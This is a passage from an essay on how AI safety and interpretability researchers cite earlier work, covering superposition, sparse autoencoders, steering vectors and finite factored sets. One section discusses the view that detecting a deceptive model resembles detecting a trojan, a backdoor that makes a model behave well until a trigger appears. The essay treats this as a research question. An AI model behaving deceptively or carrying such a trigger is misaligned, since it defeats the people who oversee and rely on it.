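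The comparison group would be academics who use the same operation. The study could identify them with Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, which classifies a paper by whether its lead authors entered the field through the alignment community or have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. It would need a third category for mixed teams, which became common after 2023. Sorting papers by whether they use the label "mechanistic interpretability" would not work, because academics have increasingly adopted it. If more of them did so each year, the share of papers with that label that cite Pearl would rise even if forum researchers did not change what they cite.

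Two people who did not know the hypothesis would then code each text separately. They would record whether it leaves out the causal work, only names it, or uses a definition or method from it, and whether it credits the right source for the operation it uses. Academic databases can help with a first pass. Semantic Scholar, which Mosbach and colleagues used, labels citations by purpose, such as background or use of a method. People would have to code the forum posts by hand.

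Suppose the share of forum texts that use the causal literature rose from 20% before 2023 to 60% afterwards, while the academics' share rose from 50% to 70%. (These figures are invented.) The change particular to the forum community would be

(60 − 20) − (70 − 50) = 20 percentage points.

The academics' increase represents the effect of everything that influenced both groups, such as Vig and Geiger becoming better known. The calculation is valid only if these influences would have affected both groups equally, which is questionable because one group started with much less room to increase.

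Even then, the remaining 20 points could come from several causes. The study could separate them by also recording citations of some other neglected literature that had nothing to do with the overlap. Casper's complaint supplies a candidate, the research on "entanglement" in neural networks, which he thought safety researchers had neglected in their work on superposition. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

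| Explanation | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Peer review | References appear between the first preprint and the accepted version, mostly where a referee asked for them |
| Reading guides | Newcomers' references match the guides they used, including the guides' omissions and mistakes |
| Search with language models | The authors who used these tools improve most, on both literatures |
| Ordinary forgetting | Authors in both communities leave out papers they knew about equally often |
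| Learning of the overlap | Citations of causal work rise soon after early 2023, and citations of work on entanglement do not |

The researchers can't tell from the documents alone whether an author forgot a paper or had never heard of it. They would have to ask, preferably soon after publication, and show each author a list of titles that includes a few invented ones. If many authors claim to remember the invented papers, their answers about the real ones are not very reliable.

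Treating the texts as independent would also be a mistake, because a few people wrote many of them. The study should report how much of the increase remains when texts by the most prolific authors are excluded. There may be too few forum texts from before 2023 to measure a small change.

An experiment would give more convincing evidence of the effect of knowing the history. A training programme such as MATS could give a randomly chosen half of its trainees a short account of mediation analysis and causal abstraction, then compare the papers the two halves write. With 30 papers from each half, if 30% of one set and 60% of the other used the causal literature, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance. If the shares were 30% and 45%, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. The trainees would also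 talk to each other, so some of those not given the account would probably hear about Pearl anyway.

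## Did citing of earlier work improve in other research areas?

If learning that their methods overlapped with older causal research made forum and lab researchers read more widely, their citations on other topics should also have improved after early 2023. We can ask three questions about each topic. Did the first widely read forum or lab text cite the closest earlier work? If not, did anyone correct the omission? Are more recent texts better at citing earlier work?

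In other research areas, changes in how forum researchers cite earlier work don't line up with when interpretability methods were matched to older causal research. For superposition, most of the improvement came before the match. For sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, the first forum texts already cited a good deal of earlier work, and some texts from 2025 cite less. Outside interpretability, the complaints about reinvention are mostly too vague to test.

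### Superposition

Superposition lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, because each concept gets a direction across the neurons instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read off a concept, we multiply each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's direction, add the results, and replace a negative sum with zero.

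If only the first concept is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each concept appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together.

Research on disentanglement was the main example in Stephen Casper's February 2023 complaint that safety researchers ignored outside work. He traced it to Bengio and colleagues, who in 2012 described neural representations as "entangled" when they mix several factors. By 2022, the literature on disentangling them was large enough to have its own survey. Casper also found that Arora and colleagues had used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the vectors that represent words with several meanings. Articles by Chris Olah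 and colleagues in 2017 and 2020 had introduced the safety community to neurons that respond to unrelated things. According to Casper, only the 2020 article mentioned the disentanglement literature, in a brief remark without a citation.

The first widely read texts therefore fail the test, but citing improved early. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers published a study of superposition in very small networks. Its related-work section has separate headings for disentanglement, theories of neural coding in neuroscience, and compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. Casper himself called this discussion "much more thorough". The study appeared about three months before the causal scrubbing post, so the discussion of that post can't have prompted the improvement.

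The Anthropic researchers also used some of the older work. Compressed sensing is about recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. If the list has n numbers and k of them are not zero, the number of measurements has to be at least of the order of

k × log(n/k).

In a network, the concepts are the list and the neurons are the measurements, so the minimum number of measurements limits how much superposition is possible. If each concept is active a fraction p of the time, k is about p × n, and the minimum becomes p × n × log(1/p). Ignoring a constant factor, this allows about 4 concepts per neuron when each is active 10% of the time, and about 22 when each is active 1% of the time. Few forum researchers have used causal abstraction as directly as this.

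The study still missed the earliest use of the idea. Its first version named two origins for superposition in neural networks, neither of them Arora's work. In the current web version, the researchers call Arora's work the earliest reference they know of. They have also added a discussion of sparse coding, at least part of which they wrote after December 2022, and a list of connections that readers pointed out after publication. Readers' comments led to a corrected text, unlike with the causal scrubbing post. Casper had discussed his complaint with Olah, which may have helped, but the researchers don't say who told them about Arora.

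Anthropic's citations were also uneven within 2022. Casper criticised another of its papers from that year, which proposed making neurons in a layer compete so that each would respond to fewer concepts. He said the paper barely mentioned earlier work on such competition, which AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had used in some form.

Anthropic's researchers returned to neuroscience in *Distributed Representations* (May 2023) because people often asked them how superposition related to the older idea of distributed representations. Suppose a network has to represent 16 items, made up of four shapes in four colours. It could use 16 neurons, one for each item, or eight, one for each shape and each colour. It could also number the items in binary, which takes only four neurons because 2⁴ = 16. Neuroscientists might place all three codes on one scale from "local" to "distributed".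 Anthropic separates the two that save neurons, calling the eight-neuron code composition and the four-neuron code superposition. The difference matters because "red" has its own neuron in the eight-neuron code, while a later layer may have to combine several neurons to detect it in the binary code. The researchers took their examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, claimed no novelty, and warned that they might have missed important earlier work.

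Casper thought many of the community's contributions on superposition were "not very novel". This is fair about the basic idea but less so about the 2022 study. Researchers on disentanglement mostly try to train models in which a few important factors, such as lighting or rotation, each get their own dimension. The Anthropic researchers asked how a network fits in very many rare concepts, and found that superposition sets in abruptly as the concepts become rarer. They also noted that the chance of two concepts occurring together was not central to the neuroscience they had read, although the two-neuron example depends on it.

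Texts from 2025 vary in how well they cite earlier work. *From superposition to sparse codes* starts from the older theory, combining compressed sensing and sparse coding with results on when a trained network recovers the hidden variables behind its data. On LessWrong, however, readers were still supplying references. Under the post *alternative models of superposition*, a commenter pointed to research on associative memory and to hyperdimensional computing, which stores information by combining very long random vectors. Another reader had recommended the same field under a forum post announcing Anthropic's 2022 study.

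### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. In December 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture proposed using sparse autoencoders in an interim report on the forums, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The report helped start the wave of work on these autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues later used in their feature circuits.

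The researchers first made artificial data from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. They trained an autoencoder to reproduce the data, with a penalty proportional to how active its features were. Then they matched each true feature with the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities. With the right penalty, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true features, even when it had up to eight times as many features as it needed. The results on a small language model were unclear.

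Conjecture credited sparse coding to Olshausen and Field, who published it in 1996, and to later work in signal processing. They also cited a textbook proof and a 2022 disentanglement paper showing that autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints. This is careful citing for a text they describe as unpolished. But they did not mention that NLP researchers had used sparse coding on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Arora and colleagues did so in 2016, and Subramanian and colleagues even used a sparse autoencoder in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers from 2018 to 2023 as evidence of the NLP community's long interest in sparse representations.

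Whether the report passes the test therefore depends on what counts as the closest earlier work, because it cited the source of the mathematics but not the earlier applications to language. Later texts partly corrected this. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues presented the method as "sparse dictionary learning", an established name for it, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In October 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote that their work on sparse autoencoders built on a large body of research, especially earlier uses of dictionary learning on the internal values of neural networks.

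Citing a literature didn't mean that everyone had learned its lessons. In a later review of the Conjecture report, one of its authors wrote that the penalty probably makes autoencoders underestimate how active a feature is. A reader confirmed this with a simple case. Suppose the true value is 2 and the autoencoder guesses x. Its loss is the squared error plus the penalty:

(x − 2)² + x.

The loss is lowest where 2(x − 2) + 1 = 0, so the penalty shrinks the best guess from 2 to 1.5. Statisticians had known about this shrinkage since the 1990s, when they named a popular method with the same penalty the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", or lasso. Some of the signal-processing work that Conjecture cited also uses this penalty.

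Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many probes in the NLP literature had seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Interpretable results from a trained network therefore prove little unless a random network does worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that features from transformers with random weights were about as interpretable as features from trained ones. The first sources it cites for sparse autoencoders are Anthropic's study of superposition and the Conjecture report, both from 2022.

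### Steering vectors

Researchers can also change what a model writes by adding a vector to its internal values. Subramani, Suresh and Peters had found such steering vectors in 2022 through optimization, adjusting each vector until the model produced the text they wanted. In May 2023, a team led by Alex Turner described a simpler recipe in a forum post. They ran GPT-2 XL on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", saved its values at an early layer, and used the difference:

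new value = old value + 5 × (value on "Love" − value on "Hate").

If one of those values is 3 on the current prompt, 2 on "Love" and 1 on "Hate" (invented numbers), it becomes 3 + 5 × (2 − 1) = 8. The model completed "I hate you because" with an insult before steering and with "you're a wonderful person" when steered.

Turner and his colleagues wrote that they were not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do it without optimization. They included a literature review in an appendix. When a reader brought up research on adding and subtracting differences between models' weights, the team replied that this was a different technique but added a discussion of it to the appendix. In a later paper, they discuss Subramani and colleagues by name and trace the approach to a method from 2020.

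The narrower claim also made it easier to see what was new. The team checked whether adding a vector for "weddings" did more than adding the word to the prompt. They measured how surprising the model found various sentences, with 1 meaning no change from the unmodified model:

| Sentences | After adding the vector | After adding the word |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

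Both made wedding sentences less surprising, but the extra word also made unrelated sentences harder to predict, and the vector did not.

This is the only widely read forum text from after the causal discussion that clearly passes the test. It came three months after Casper's complaint, and the team thanked Olah, Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan (the first author of the causal scrubbing post), among others, for feedback and thoughts, so they could have learned from that episode. But they also had a more immediate reason to review the literature, because the claim to be first without optimization would have been hard to make without knowing the earlier methods.

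The 2023 paper on "representation engineering" by Zou, Hendrycks and others did worse at citing earlier work, and Yonatan Belinkov criticised it for missing precedents and baselines. The part of his post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce doesn't name the missing papers, so we can't tell whether Subramani's was one of them. Still, a forum post had discussed earlier work more openly than a research paper on a closely related method. The reverse had happened with path patching and causal scrubbing in 2022.

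By 2025, some academics were also tracing steering back only to 2023. A Stanford benchmark of steering methods introduces steering with fixed vectors by citing seven papers dated 2023 or 2024. The list includes Zou's and Turner's papers but not Subramani's.

### Finite factored sets

Casper's post also prompted readers to look for reinvention outside interpretability. One suggested that finite factored sets, a framework Scott Garrabrant presented in 2021, seemed to reinvent causal representation learning. Academics in that field try to learn which variables a causal model should contain, instead of assuming someone has already chosen them.

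Garrabrant starts from a set of possible situations and treats any way of dividing them into groups as a variable. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1, with these invented probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 6% | 14% |
| X = 1 | 56% | 24% |

X and Y are clearly related. Y is 1 in 70% of cases when X is 0, and in 30% of cases when X is 1. But this doesn't show which comes first. We can add another variable, whether X and Y match. They match in 30% of cases whatever the value of X (6 out of 20, and 24 out of 80), but in about 10% of cases when Y is 0 and 63% when Y is 1. Matching is therefore independent of X but not of Y, so in Garrabrant's framework X comes before Y. Some academic methods for discovering causes use a similar asymmetry by looking for the direction in which the noise is independent of the cause.

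A second reader followed the first reader's link and found nothing in it that did what Garrabrant's framework does. The first reader then made the narrower claim that the two approaches try to answer the same question. They added that none of the posts they had seen on finite factored sets mentioned the academic field, and that it is hard to improve on a field you aren't familiar with. A third reader replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and explicitly built on it, and that the linked academic survey describes the problem without solving it.

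Garrabrant passes the test if the closest earlier work is Pearl's theory, but he may not if it is causal representation learning. Even then, "reinventing" is a harsh word, since the survey also dates from 2021. Readers could not settle how much the two approaches have in common because nobody in the discussion worked through an example with both, as Erik Jenner and his co-authors later did for causal scrubbing and causal abstraction.

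The first reader also gave two counterexamples, saying that safety researchers in the Causal Incentives Working Group and David Krueger's lab did engage with the academic literature on causality. Both groups were part of academia, and the reader noted that academics have more incentive to relate their work to earlier research.

### Value learning and trojans

Another reader saw "similar things" in value learning, the study of how AI systems can learn what people want, but gave no examples to check. One approach to value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour. It would be surprising if safety researchers overlooked this literature, because Stuart Russell, one of its founders, is also among the best-known advocates of AI safety.

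Casper's own example was deception. He argued that finding and fixing it in a model is almost the same technical problem as finding and fixing a trojan. In both cases, the model behaves well until it meets a particular kind of input. The main difference is that an attacker usually plants a trojan by tampering with the training data, while deception would arise by accident during training. But Casper did not call this a major blind spot, because many safety researchers already understood the connection and some were doing excellent work on trojans.

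One reader thought even comparing deception to trojans was "a big stretch". Methods for detecting trojans would be enough if deception only meant behaving very differently in response to certain cues. But the reader argued that whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and that a deceptive model won't always behave very differently from an honest one. This is a good reason to treat research on trojans as relevant but incomplete, not to leave it out. Casper didn't accuse most of his colleagues of ignoring it.

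### New framings and new names

Some of these cases support the reply that a new framing of an old question can be useful. The 2022 study of superposition made the rarity of concepts central. Turner's team replaced a search for each vector with a subtraction. Garrabrant let any division of the possibilities count as a variable. None of this required leaving out the earlier work, and in the first two cases the researchers used it to explain what they had added.

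Coining new names is harder to defend. Casper argued that two groups were studying the same problems, one under "entanglement" and the other under "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and that the different terms may have kept the groups separate. A reader agreed, calling new terminology "a valuable resource that we have been spending very frivolously".

### How separate is AI safety from AI ethics?

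The best available measurement of links between AI safety and a nearby field tracks co-authorship, not citation. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and after that a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and counted the remaining 9.5% as mixed.

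They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. For collaborations involving a safety researcher the share was 73.5%, and for those involving an ethics researcher it was 68.2%. The total is higher than both of its parts because a collaboration between the fields counts against each of them separately. For every such collaboration, these percentages imply about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

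(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

This calculation doesn't count authors with a mixed record separately, although they made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The figure could be misleading if it leaves out their collaborations, since they are the most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps through shared co-authors separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. They found that 16.9% of pairs were connected within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels in the same network. So the fields are further apart than chance would produce, but the gap is moderate.

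They put more weight on how few people connect the two fields. The comparison with random networks weakens this point:

| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Co-authorships rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most of the concentration remains when the labels are random. It comes mainly from a few people who have very many co-authors, and only a little comes from the division between safety and ethics.

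Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual contact, and they acknowledge that they may have missed influence that comes from reading. Researchers can cite people they have never worked with, as Turner's team did. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts. It combines all six years into one network, so it can't show whether the fields moved closer together after 2023.

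### Complaints in 2025, and omissions by academics

In 2025 a forum reader asked why interpretability researchers still mostly ignored work from outside their own community. The reader argued that Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his research from methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods kept failing in the same ways. The reader therefore found the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders unsurprising. This is one person's impression, and the reader didn't name a paper with a missing citation, but Casper had written something similar more than two years earlier.

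The reader recommended a 2017 paper in which Jonas and Kording used the methods of neuroscience on an old microprocessor that engineers already understood completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped only one video game from working. A neuroscientist might conclude that these transistors were responsible for that game, but they perform simple operations that the game happens to need. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they disable part of a network and see a single behaviour disappear.

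Academics also omit forum work, though the examples are milder. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's 2023 paper and to Cunningham and colleagues, but not to the Conjecture report that came before both. The omission is small because one of the report's authors supervised Cunningham's project. Saphra and Wiegreffe do cite a 2020 LessWrong post for the logit lens, a way of reading a model's intermediate predictions. Forum work often seems to reach academics once someone has turned it into a paper, as happened with the Conjecture report and Turner's post.

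Academics sometimes can't find the original source by their usual methods. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for texts that mention both mechanistic interpretability and machine learning. They found only 23 from 2024, far fewer than the ICML workshop had accepted that year, whereas "interpretable machine learning" alone returned 960. They explain that some relevant papers never use the term "mechanistic interpretability", and that much of the research appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases don't list. Forum researchers can usually find earlier academic work with an ordinary search engine if they know the right name, but an academic who follows the standard procedure for a systematic review can miss the forum post that introduced a method even if they know every name for it.
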